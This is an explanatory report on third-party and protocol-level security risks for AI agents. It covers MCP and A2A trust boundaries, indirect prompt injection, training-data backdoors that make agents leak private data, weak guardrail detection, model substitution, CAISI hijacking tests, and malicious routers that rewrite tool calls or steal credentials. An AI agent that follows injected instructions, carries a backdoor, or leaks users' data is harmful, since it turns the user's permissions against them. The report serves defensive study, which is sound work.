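# Third-party and protocol-level security risks in AI agent ecosystems

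## How an agent is built from other parties' parts

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, the software carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes its next request based on that result. The application that runs the loop, called the host, holds the user's permissions (logins, file access, the right to send email) and connects the model to its tools. Coding assistants such as Claude Code work this way, and so do programs that handle a firm's paperwork.

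Few agents come from a single maker. The model usually runs on another company's computers, and strangers write many of the tools. A third party is anyone, other than the user and the host's operator, who supplies a part the agent relies on. Some of these parts are agent infrastructure, the shared systems and protocols through which agents interact with the world. Each dependence gives someone a way to harm the user, deliberately or through carelessness.

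A firm might use an agent to process its suppliers' invoices. The firm runs the host itself but rents the model. It reaches the model through a router, a service that passes requests to one or more model providers and returns their answers. The agent reads mail through a program that someone else wrote. To match invoices to orders, it follows a skill package, a downloaded folder of written instructions and scripts. It sends tax questions to an agent run by another company. When everything is in order, it enters the payment in the firm's accounts with a tool built into the host.

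### One turn of the loop

An employee types a request to check the morning's invoices. The host assembles the context, which is all the text the model will read: the developer's standing instructions, the employee's request, a description of every available tool, the relevant pages of the skill package, and a record of what has happened so far. The host sends this text to the router, which forwards it to the model provider.

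The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and fills in its parameters, for example a mail search with a date and the word "invoice". The call has no effect until the host acts on it. As the architecture overview of the Model Context Protocol describes, the host intercepts the call, passes it to the program that offers the tool, and adds the result to the conversation. The host then sends the context back to the model with the call and its result included. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

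The model produces text, and the host acts on that text with the firm's permissions, so the model never accesses the mailbox or the accounts directly. The model's input is also text, much of it written by people the firm doesn't know.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Conventional software can keep commands separate from data. A well-written database program fixes the command first and supplies the customer's name separately, so the database treats the name as data even if it looks like a command. A language model lacks this separation and receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the body of a supplier's email as one sequence. Hosts label the source of each part, and developers train models to treat the parts according to those labels, but this behavior is a learned tendency and can fail.

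In indirect prompt injection, a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if the user had given them. A fraudster might do this without logging in to anything, by sending an invoice with an instruction for any assistant that reads it to pay into a new bank account.

This makes the assistant what security engineers have long called a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The assistant can enter payments in the firm's accounts, which the fraudster cannot do directly. Ordinary access control does little to stop this, because the request comes from a program that is authorized to make it.

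A bearer token is a digital credential that works for whoever holds it, so a thief who copies the mail program's token can read the mailbox from anywhere. A program's software supply chain is all the packages and services it depends on, including those its suppliers depend on. An attacker who corrupts one popular package reaches everyone who installs it. An agent's supply chain also includes prose, since a skill package or a tool description can change what the agent does without containing any code.

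### The two protocols

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), in public use since November 2024, is an open standard that lets a host discover and use tools and data sources. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host coordinates the system and enforces security policy. It contains clients, which are connectors that each communicate with exactly one server. A server is a program that can offer the host tools, which are functions the model can call; resources, which are data such as the contents of a file; and prompts, which are reusable templates for requests.

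A local server runs someone else's code on the user's own machine, while a remote server runs the code elsewhere and receives the user's data.

The client learns what a server can do by asking for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and a definition of the parameters. The host then merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model. Text written by a server's author can therefore enter the context before the agent has used any of that server's tools.

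One of MCP's stated design principles is that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers; the full history stays with the host. This limits what a server can read but does much less to limit what it can write, since descriptions and results from every server reach the same model. Risk is therefore a property of the session and not of any single server, a point made in a Model Context Protocol (2026) post on tool annotations. For example, the invoice assistant's mail tool reads private messages, some of them from strangers, and its link to the tax agent sends data out of the firm. Either might be acceptable alone, but with both, an injected instruction could cause the assistant to send private messages out of the firm.

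How far the protocol protects anyone depends on three capitalised words, whose meanings the internet's standards engineers fixed in 1997 in a document called RFC 2119. MUST marks an absolute requirement. SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason, after weighing the consequences. MAY marks a free choice. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) has examples of all three:

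- Clients MUST treat annotations, a server's optional notes on how its tools behave, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.
- There SHOULD always be a human in the loop who can refuse a tool call.
- A server's set of tools MAY change over time.

A host that runs every call without asking anyone can still comply with MCP if its developers had reasons for this. Even a MUST requirement only constrains developers who intend to follow it. For example, servers MUST sanitise their tools' output, which is a sensible requirement, but a hostile server can ignore it. These rules come from the 28 July 2026 revision, which the Model Context Protocol versioning page lists as current.

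The second protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), covers delegation. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes it as an open standard for communication between independent and "potentially opaque" agents, which can work together without access to each other's internal state. The client sends a task, and the server carries it out. The client finds the server through an Agent Card, a file in which the server agent describes itself. According to the A2A project's introduction, the card covers the agent's capabilities, skills, address and login requirements. (These skills are advertised abilities and are unrelated to skill packages.) The server agent may use another model, other tools and another set of third parties, none of which the client needs to see.

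### Who controls what in the invoice assistant

The table describes each part of the example. The last two columns give outer limits, which a careful host can narrow, for example by running scripts in a sealed environment or asking an employee to confirm each payment.

| Part | Who controls it | What they can see | What they can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The firm | Everything | Any action the firm's permissions allow |
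| Model | The model provider | The full context of each request | Any answer or tool call |
| Router | The router's operator | Requests and answers as they pass through | Altered, withheld or redirected requests and answers |
| Mail server (MCP) | Its author and, if it is remote, its operator | The calls sent to it and the mailbox its token opens | New text in the context; misuse of the mailbox; if local, code running on the firm's machine |
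| Skill package | Its author and the marketplace that distributes it | Nothing until its scripts run, then whatever they can reach | A changed way of working; scripts running with the host's rights |
| Tax agent (A2A) | The other company and its suppliers | The invoice details it receives | A wrong answer; new text in the context; onward disclosure |
| Incoming mail | Anyone who knows the address | Nothing, unless the agent replies | New text in the context |

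The senders in the last row supply no component, and the firm has no contract with most of them, but their text reaches the model the same way as everyone else's. Although the router's job is only to pass messages along, it sees nearly as much as the host does.

### Three places where a flaw can sit

When something goes wrong, the remedy depends on where the fault lies. A component may itself be hostile, whether its maker intended that or an intruder took it over. Suppose the developer of the mail server publishes an update that sends a copy of every email to his own address. The host has no bug, and the messages between client and server follow the protocol. The firm has to notice the copying, remove the server and replace its token.

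Software written in good faith can also have bugs. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. An OAuth token is normally meant for one service. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes what can happen when a server doesn't check which service a token was issued for. The server may accept tokens issued for other services, so a token that an employee granted to a calendar application might also give access to the mail server. If the server then forwards the token unchanged to another service, it can become a confused deputy. The server's programmers can fix this on their own by adding the check.

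A gap in a protocol permits an attack even when every party follows the specification. MCP's login procedure had such a gap until July 2026. In OAuth, an authorization server gives the client a short-lived code, which the client exchanges for a token. A client that uses several authorization servers, one of them hostile, can lose track of which server issued a code and send a valid code to the wrong one. According to the notes on the July revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026), authorization servers should now name themselves in the reply, and clients must check the name before they redeem the code. Before that, a client could follow MCP's rules and still send a code to the wrong server. No single vendor could close the gap for everyone, so the standard had to change. Clients and authorization servers now have to adopt the change, and because the notes say only that authorization servers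 "should" name themselves, the protection presumably depends on how many of them do.

Not every weakness of an agent that uses MCP is a weakness of MCP. The post on tool annotations points out that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted power to run commands leak data, whether that power came through the protocol or was built into the host. According to the post, MCP adds to the risk by making dangerous combinations easy for users to assemble. That seems right, though ease matters a good deal when the number of available parts is growing quickly.

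### How many tools there are, and what they do

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, has the broadest count of those parts. Stein gathered 73,338 candidate entries from GitHub and from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, then removed duplicates, projects that no GitHub user had starred, and entries that were not servers or did not clearly define their tools. That left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026. In January 2025 the total was about 4,888.

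A language model then sorted the tools into three kinds: perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen human experts labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. Over the sixteen months the share of action tools rose from 27% to 65%. (The UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, a short web summary of the study, has 24% as the starting point in a chart caption.)

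That rise is in the share of downloads; action tools make up only 36% of the collection by number. The growth came mainly from packages that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Stein could match download figures to only 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, and downloads measure installations rather than how often tools are called. He also credits each installation equally to every tool on the server, so a server with one tool for reading and nine for writing counts mostly as action even if its users only read. The data omit remote servers that need no download and the connectors built into commercial chatbots. Stein warns that the data may mostly show what developers are trying out. They are reasonable evidence of a shift among developers, but weak evidence of what agents routinely do in ordinary firms.

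The trend still matters for security. Stein notes that an agent is more likely to encounter malicious instructions when it browses the open web, and that it can act on them only if it has tools for taking action. The browser packages behind the rise provide both web access and such tools. Many of the parts also come from makers without an established reputation. Servers that public lists mark as the official product of a registered company account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads, and servers from other makers account for the remaining 33 million or so.

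Software development still accounts for most of this activity, with 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Financial uses are a smaller share but are growing fast. Stein counted 47 public servers that could execute payments in January 2025 and 1,578 in February 2026.

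## Models from third parties: hidden behaviour, substitution and weak resistance

A payment tool acts on whatever call the model writes, so the firm with the invoice assistant has good reason to check its rented model before connecting it to the accounts. Suppose it runs a few hundred sample invoices through the model, some with injected instructions. The model handles the ordinary invoices correctly and ignores the injected instructions, so the firm concludes that the model is safe to build on.

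This conclusion rests on four assumptions. The tests must reveal any harmful behaviour the model has. The model in use next month must be the one the firm tested. Attackers must be no better than the firm's testers at making the model misbehave. And a model that behaves well in tests must also be safe as an agent with real tools and permissions.

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input, so a test without the trigger won't reveal it. Substitution means that a service runs a different model from the one it names, so the firm's test results apply to the wrong model. Weak resistance to indirect prompt injection means that the model follows hidden instructions too readily. It requires no wrongdoing by any supplier, and a test with weak attacks may not reveal it. Planting a backdoor takes some influence over the model's training or files,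 whereas anyone who can email the firm can exploit weak resistance.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the model gets better at predicting its training text. If some of that text pairs an odd phrase with a certain behaviour, the model learns to produce the behaviour after the phrase. The rest of the text doesn't contain the phrase, so it doesn't correct the behaviour. Ordinary tests miss this backdoor because they don't contain the phrase either. A list of 10,000 words yields a trillion possible three-word triggers, so a tester who doesn't know the right one is very unlikely to hit on it.

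An attacker can plant the pairing during pretraining, when the model learns from a huge collection of text taken largely from the public web, or during fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples. Someone who publishes a model can also alter its weights directly.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker must control some percentage of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%, to poison a model. If that were true, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on more text. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents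 into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then gibberish.

The attack counted as a success if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score of how improbable a text is, and treated a rise of 50 as noticeable damage. With 250 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

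For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. To poison 0.1% of the text, an attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same average length. One person could write 250 web pages, but the pages would still have to end up in the training set. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of one widely used training dataset.

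The pattern held for a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and it also held in fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes the weights), to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service gave the same result.

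Gibberish is simple to learn, however, and the study leaves open whether a more complex behaviour, such as a malicious action by an agent in a specific context, would take more documents. The largest model tested is also small compared with those behind commercial agents. Most importantly, the study did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The study is good evidence that planting a simple backdoor takes few documents, but it doesn't show that such a backdoor would reach users.

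### Backdoors that make tool calls

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned open-weight models to act as agents on two standard benchmarks. In τ-Bench, the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline by calling tools, and in WebArena it operates websites. A backdoor in these models made the agent send the user's private information to an attacker's server when a trigger appeared in something it read.

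An attacker who supplies training examples needs to poison only a small share of the training set. In the shop setting, adding 100 poisoned examples to about 4,000 clean ones made the agent leak data in 97% of tasks. With 80 poisoned examples, it leaked data in 1% of tasks, and with 40, in none. On WebArena, 454 poisoned examples in a set of about 45,000 produced a leak rate of 99%.

The attacker may not need access to the training examples. Developers increasingly train a small agent on recordings of a larger agent at work. If the larger agent visits a web page with a hidden instruction and obeys it, the smaller agent learns from the recording to obey it too. Boisvert and colleagues call this environment poisoning. After this training, the smaller agent leaked data in all τ-Bench tasks and 92% of WebArena tasks.

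The hidden instruction itself served as the trigger, so prompt injection could explain some of the effect. To check, the researchers gave the same instruction to the small agents before training, and it worked in 17% of τ-Bench tasks and 41% of WebArena tasks. The training therefore accounts for most of the effect on τ-Bench and about half of it on WebArena.

A firm that downloads a backdoored model can't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove the backdoor. The researchers trained compromised models further on thousands of clean examples, and the attack still worked more than 90% of the time on τ-Bench and every time on WebArena. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for completing the task. Task success rose from 35% to 45% while the attack rate stayed above 99%, so a firm that measured only task completion would see the improvement and miss the attack.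 An agent that completes the task and also leaks the data earns the full reward, so this kind of training doesn't discourage the leak.

The persistence result seems to conflict with the gradual weakening that Souly and colleagues found, but the two experiments differ a lot. Boisvert and colleagues started with heavily poisoned models. Half of the training examples on τ-Bench and a quarter on WebArena carried the backdoor. A backdoor planted in a smaller share of the examples might fade sooner.

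In their other experiments, with 5% of the examples poisoned, the attack rate was 47% in a model with 3 billion weights and nearly 100% in models with 7 to 32 billion, so a larger model offered no protection. Triggers made of random characters were much harder to teach. With the same amount of poisoned data, a random trigger of 100 tokens (words or fragments of words) worked 8% of the time, compared with 98% for one that resembled normal web page text. This may push attackers towards natural-looking triggers. A tester has a slightly better chance of finding these by accident, but they also make poisoned examples harder to spot in the training data.

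### What detectors catch

Boisvert and colleagues gave the poisoned training data to four guardrail models, which read text and flag harmful content. They also tried Watch the Weights, a method that monitors a model's internal activity while it runs. A useful detector flags many poisoned items and few clean ones.

| Detector | WebArena: poisoned flagged | WebArena: clean flagged | τ-Bench: poisoned flagged | τ-Bench: clean flagged |
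|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.9% |
| AprielGuard | 3.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.5% | 9.3% | 7.8% | 51.8% |
| Watch the Weights | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97% |

The guardrails have little to detect because the trigger resembles ordinary page text and the leak an ordinary tool call. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the clean τ-Bench data because customer-service conversations contain addresses and card numbers.

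Watch the Weights subtracts the weights of an earlier version of the model from those of the fine-tuned version to find the main directions in which fine-tuning moved them. It then records how strongly the model's activity follows these directions on clean examples and raises an alarm when a new input falls outside the normal range. The method caught every attack, but it also flagged nearly every legitimate task, so its alarms did almost nothing to distinguish the two. The researchers attribute the false alarms to the calibration. On τ-Bench, for instance, most of the clean examples were general tool-calling exercises, which made real airline tasks look abnormal. Better examples might reduce the false alarms, but a firm that downloads a model may not know what normal activity looks like for it. The firm may also lack a trustworthy earlier version to subtract.

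The best screening result was for environment poisoning on WebArena, where AprielGuard caught 69% of the poisoned recordings with no false alarms. More than 370 poisoned examples would still remain in the set, and in the direct poisoning experiments the attack began to work at 225.

Another option is to monitor an agent's behaviour. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (2025) does this to detect poisoned training data and compromised tools. It excludes direct tampering with the weights, on the grounds that detecting it requires inspecting the model itself. Behavioural monitoring also can't detect a backdoor while it is dormant, because it produces no suspicious behaviour.

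Researchers have continued to develop new attacks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviews 116 papers published up to April 2026, including one on an attack on individual neurons that survives training on human feedback, a common way to make models behave well. Only 18 of the papers are primarily about defences, though one person sorted all the papers, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. Chu also concludes that no benchmark in the collection tests for attacks that lie dormant in a model's weights, which seems to conflict with the survey's own description of BackdoorLLM as a comprehensive benchmark of eight backdoor strategies. None of this research gives a firm a detector with an acceptable error rate for a model it has just downloaded.

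### Checking which model answers

A firm that rents a model sends text to a service and gets text back, without seeing which weights produced the answer. The service has a motive to cheat, since a smaller model costs less to run. It may also switch models for innocent reasons, such as an upgrade. (Tampering with individual answers on their way to the firm is a separate problem.)

If the weights are public, the firm can run the real model itself and compare its answers with the provider's. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model often gives different answers to the same question, and the comparison has to be statistical.

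Suppose the firm asks for a number between one and ten. The real model picks seven 60% of the time, and a cheaper substitute picks it 40% of the time. With about 95 answers from the service and 95 from the reference copy, a standard test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Longer answers need a measure of how similar two texts are, written k(x, y). One common statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), compares similarity within each group of answers to similarity between the groups:

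MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are answers from the reference copy, and y and y′ are answers from the service. If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. The tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates each time to see how large a value chance alone could produce. If only 1% of the shuffles give a value as large as the original grouping, the two sources probably differ.

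These tests have several weaknesses:

- A service can substitute only some of the time. If it uses the cheaper model for one request in ten, the share of sevens drops from 60% to just 58%, and the firm needs about 9,500 answers from each side instead of 95.
- A service that recognises the test questions can send them to the real model.
- A closed model has no public reference copy. The firm can compare a reseller with the developer's own service, but it has nothing to compare the developer's service with.
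- A copy with a backdoor can match the original on every question that lacks the trigger.

The opposite error is also possible, because honest services differ too. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested a Chinese open-weight model. CAISI ran a version with reduced numerical precision because Z.ai, the developer, seemed to serve that version to its own users. For the mathematics tests, CAISI also gave the model a prompt from Z.ai, without which its scores were 5 to 10% lower. A comparison of honest services could pick up differences like these.

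Benchmark scores are a poor way to identify a model because different models can score almost the same. CAISI reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2, which is a sensible way to check that the model was set up correctly. On one of those benchmarks, a set of graduate-level science questions called GPQA Diamond, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90.4%, each with a margin of error of about two points. A service could swap any of these models for another without noticeably changing the score. The gaps are wider on harder tests. On a test of writing software exploits, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Opus 4.8 scored 38%.

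A firm that downloads a model's weights no longer has to trust a service to run the right model, but it may download the wrong one. Hubs for sharing models, such as Hugging Face, identify each model by an account name and a model name. If an owner deletes or renames an account and the hub lets someone else register the old name, the new owner can upload a different model at the same address. Programs that fetch the model by name will then download the new files without any warning. An attacker can therefore replace the model without breaking into anything, and the firm's records will still show the name of a model that passed its tests.

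To guard against substitution, a firm can keep its own copy of the model files it tested, or record their hash (a short fingerprint calculated from the contents) and refuse any files that don't match. A matching hash shows that the files haven't changed since the test, but not that they were harmless to begin with. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, makes the same point about signatures and attestations (verifiable statements about a component by a trusted party).

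### How well models resist injected instructions

CAISI also tests how easily an attacker can take over an agent through text that the agent reads, which it calls agent hijacking. In September 2025 it published results comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four US models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than those built on the US frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login credentials.

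A ratio doesn't show the underlying rates, which a firm needs to know. Rates of 1% and 12% give a ratio of 12, and so do rates of 7% and 84%, but the two cases call for quite different precautions. The announcement gives no rates and doesn't make clear which of the four reference models count as "frontier". It also came with a statement by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted", which is a reason to look closely at the method. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that the testers ran the models from downloaded weights. The results therefore don't cover any extra protections in DeepSeek's own service.

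CAISI's later results are less uniform. Its published findings on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, two more Chinese open-weight models, include no hijacking results, but its July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 does. The testers hid attacks in the emails, calendar events and documents of a simulated office where the agents worked. From 31 publicly known attacks, they used a separate set of examples to choose the most effective one for each combination of model, attacker's task and type of material, then measured how often it worked. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

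The testers then used an automated system that keeps devising new attacks against a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but not for as long as the closed US models. This test covered only one attack task and one type of material, with five independent runs, so CAISI (2026) describes GLM-5.2 as "potentially more robust" than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested.

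CAISI deliberately tested the US and Chinese models under different conditions. It tested GPT-5.5 and the Opus models with their developers' protections, including filters in some cases. It tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 without additional protections, as a user who runs the weights would get them. The comparison is useful to a firm choosing between those two arrangements, but it can't show how much of the difference comes from the models themselves. CAISI also warns that the Chinese models might give different results when used through hosting services. The hijacking test is private, which prevents developers from training for it but also prevents outsiders from checking it.

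Political bias seems unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because the same agency later reported that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had no failures against public attacks. That result also shows that knowing a model's country of origin is a poor substitute for testing the model.

Human attackers tested a wider range of models in a public contest described in CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models, and they succeeded at least once against every model. This alone is little evidence of how weak the models are, since each faced about 19,000 attempts on average. Resistance varied widely between models and did not consistently rise with capability, so a firm can't rely on the most capable model being resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were especially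 likely to work on the less resistant ones, but the reverse was not true. A firm that tests a resistant model with attacks that beat a less resistant one may therefore learn very little.

CAISI argues that hijacking tests need to adapt, because a new system may block every known attack and still fall to a new one. A fixed list of attacks measures resistance only to the attacks on it. Even a perfect score on that list leaves some doubt, because a model that fails 3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 independent attempts without a failure.

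### From a tested model to a safe agent

Even if the firm uses one fixed version of the model, screens the training data it controls and hires people to test the model with new attacks, a low failure rate does not guarantee a safe agent. Safety also depends on how often attackers can try and what happens when they succeed.

Emails cost almost nothing to send. If an injection works once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 messages has a 63% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not fully independent, and 1,000 strange invoices might attract attention. But an attacker can also learn from failures and improve the message, which is not included in the calculation.

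A failure rate that is acceptable in one agent can be too dangerous in another. An error by an agent that only summarises invoices can mislead an employee, whereas an error by one that can pay into any bank account can lose the money before anyone notices. Testing the model alone doesn't capture this difference, because the tools and permissions belong to the agent.

Who ran the evaluation also matters. In DeepSeek's own tests, V4 Pro was roughly level with US models released about two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests, some of them non-public, it was level with one released about eight months earlier. Those tests measured capability. Developers' claims about security are harder to check, so they deserve at least as much caution. Z.ai published no agent security results for GLM-5.2.

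A failed test is easier to interpret than a pass, because if a public attack takes over the model in the firm's own setup, the firm knows it has a problem. A pass shows only that this version of the model, with these settings and tools, resisted these attacks at roughly this rate. This helps the firm choose between models, but it does not justify letting the invoice assistant pay into a new bank account without asking an employee. The firm should repeat the test whenever the version, settings or tools change.

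## Routers between the agent and the model

The firm's tests cover the model's output, but a malicious router can change that output before the host receives it and acts on it.

A router gives the firm one address and one key for many models. In the arrangement that *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes, the host sends each request with a key that the router issued. The router checks the key, picks one of its own accounts with a model provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then passes the answer back and records the usage for billing.

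Developers use routers because one account replaces several, the router can save money by choosing a cheaper model, and it can try another provider if one fails. Some firms run router software themselves. Others use a commercial service such as OpenRouter, which offers more than 400 models, or buy access from a small reseller. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports over 240 million downloads of the ready-to-run package of LiteLLM, the dominant open-source router. The number of users is much smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

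### Why the router can read everything

TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic, protects a connection between two endpoints. With a router there are two such connections:

1. The host encrypts the request and sends it to the router.
2. The router decrypts the request, checks the key and chooses an account.
3. The router encrypts the request again and sends it to the provider over a second connection.
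4. The provider's answer comes back over the second connection. The router decrypts it, encrypts it for the first connection and sends it to the host.

An eavesdropper can't read either connection, but the router is an endpoint of both. It has the whole exchange in plain text, including the invoices, any passwords in the context and the model's tool calls. It doesn't need to break any encryption, because the firm chose to connect to it.

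TLS lets the host verify that an answer came from the router, but not that the router passed on the provider's answer unchanged. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) reports that no provider enforces a cryptographic check between the client and the model. This is a protocol-level gap in how providers offer their models, and it exists whether or not an agent uses MCP.

### Why an altered tool call is worse than an altered reply

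A host can carry out an altered tool call immediately, with the firm's permissions, whereas a person who receives an altered chat reply still has to read it, believe it and act on it.

Suppose the model correctly writes a call to pay a known supplier, and the router changes the account number. The call is still in the right format, and the model's explanation still describes the right payment. Even a model that resists every prompt injection can't prevent this, because the router changes the call after the model writes it. With a coding agent, the altered call might be a command that runs on the developer's computer.

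Liu and colleagues describe two basic attacks, in which the router rewrites tool calls or copies secrets out of the traffic. They add two variants of the first that are harder to catch. The router can replace the name of a software package in an install command with that of a malicious lookalike, which gets past a filter that only checks web addresses. It can also wait for a trigger, such as a particular tool, keyword or number of requests, as a backdoored model does.

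### How many routers attack their users

To find out whether this happens in practice, Liu and colleagues bought access to 28 routers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public online communities. As bait, they used login details for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and the private key to a wallet holding ether, a cryptocurrency. The researchers owned both, so they could see if anyone else used them.

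One paid router and eight free ones injected malicious code. Two routers used triggers to evade detection. Seventeen touched the AWS credentials, and one drained ether from the wallet. Fu and colleagues later summarised these results as 9 routers injecting malicious tool calls, 2 using adaptive evasion and 18 abusing credentials, out of 428. The 18 appears to be the 17 AWS cases plus the wallet case.

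The definitions were fairly strict. According to passages quoted in Blake Crosley's *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, a router counted as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into a command or package under an attacker's control. An AWS credential counted as touched only if someone later used it. That use doesn't prove the router's operator stole the credential, since an intruder could have taken it from the router.

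About 2% of the routers injected code, but that isn't an estimate for routers in general. Most of the sample came from Chinese-language markets and communities, two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers, and the study left out enterprise and invitation-only services. Even if the 28 paid routers were a random sample, finding one malicious router among them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. Within the sampled market, the counts are probably too low, because some routers' triggers may never have occurred and some thieves may not have used what they stole.

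Even a router with an honest operator may be unsafe, because it can buy its access from someone else. The researchers deliberately leaked an OpenAI key, which strangers used to generate 100 million tokens. They also set up poorly secured decoys, which handled 2 billion billed tokens of other people's traffic. This traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running in "YOLO mode", in which it acts without asking for approval.

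### What agents do with an altered answer

Fu and colleagues tested what happens after a router tampers with a model's answer. They recorded models' answers on three real bug-fixing tasks, then replayed them to coding agents through their own router. In each run, the router inserted one malicious tool call at a random point. They wrote 400 such calls by hand and tried each on all three tasks, for 1,200 runs per configuration.

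The router injected the malicious call in one of four ways: it replaced the model's answer with the call, added the call to the end of the answer, rewrote the explanation to fit the call, or used a model to regenerate the whole answer so that no join was visible. None of the four agents tested (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) blocked any of the injected calls.

This result is partly expected, because the agents in these runs could act without approval. They also blocked nothing in more restrictive modes, however. Claude Code's planning mode is supposed to be read-only, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, and the injected call doesn't come from the model. Some other modes have an automated reviewer, but its requests went through the same router.

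The researchers left out the mode in which a person approves each step, so the study can't show how much approval would help. An employee might well notice a payment to an unfamiliar account, but a developer approving the fortieth command of the afternoon might miss a harmful one that comes with a plausible explanation. Fu and colleagues say that most users of coding agents turn these approvals off.

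Developers may not notice the attack from the results, because the task success rate fell by between 0.9 and 7.3 percentage points, depending on the model. The study is limited to three tasks and one run of each combination. It also measures the calls that agents failed to block, not the damage those calls did.

### Checks on the user's side

Fu and colleagues then tested two kinds of check with Claude Code. One is an allowlist that permits only approved web domains and software packages. In the other, a second model reviews a tool call before the agent carries it out. This reviewer connected directly to its provider, unlike the agents' built-in reviewers. The ranges in the table cover the four methods of tampering.

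| Check | Malicious calls blocked | Share of all blocked calls that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 31–44% | 30–44% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40–64% | 21–26% |
| Review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39–62% | 9–14% |
| Review by Kimi-2.7 Code | 40–50% | 41–53% |
| Review by Qwen3.6-Plus | 51–64% | 15–20% |

An allowlist can't catch a malicious call that names no domain or package, such as one that writes a security hole into a file. The reviewers never saw calls that edit existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious samples.

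Blocking half of the attacks offers limited protection because a malicious router, like the sender of injected emails, can keep trying. With five independent attempts, it would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. A blocked call could alert the user before an attack succeeds, but only if someone looks into it.

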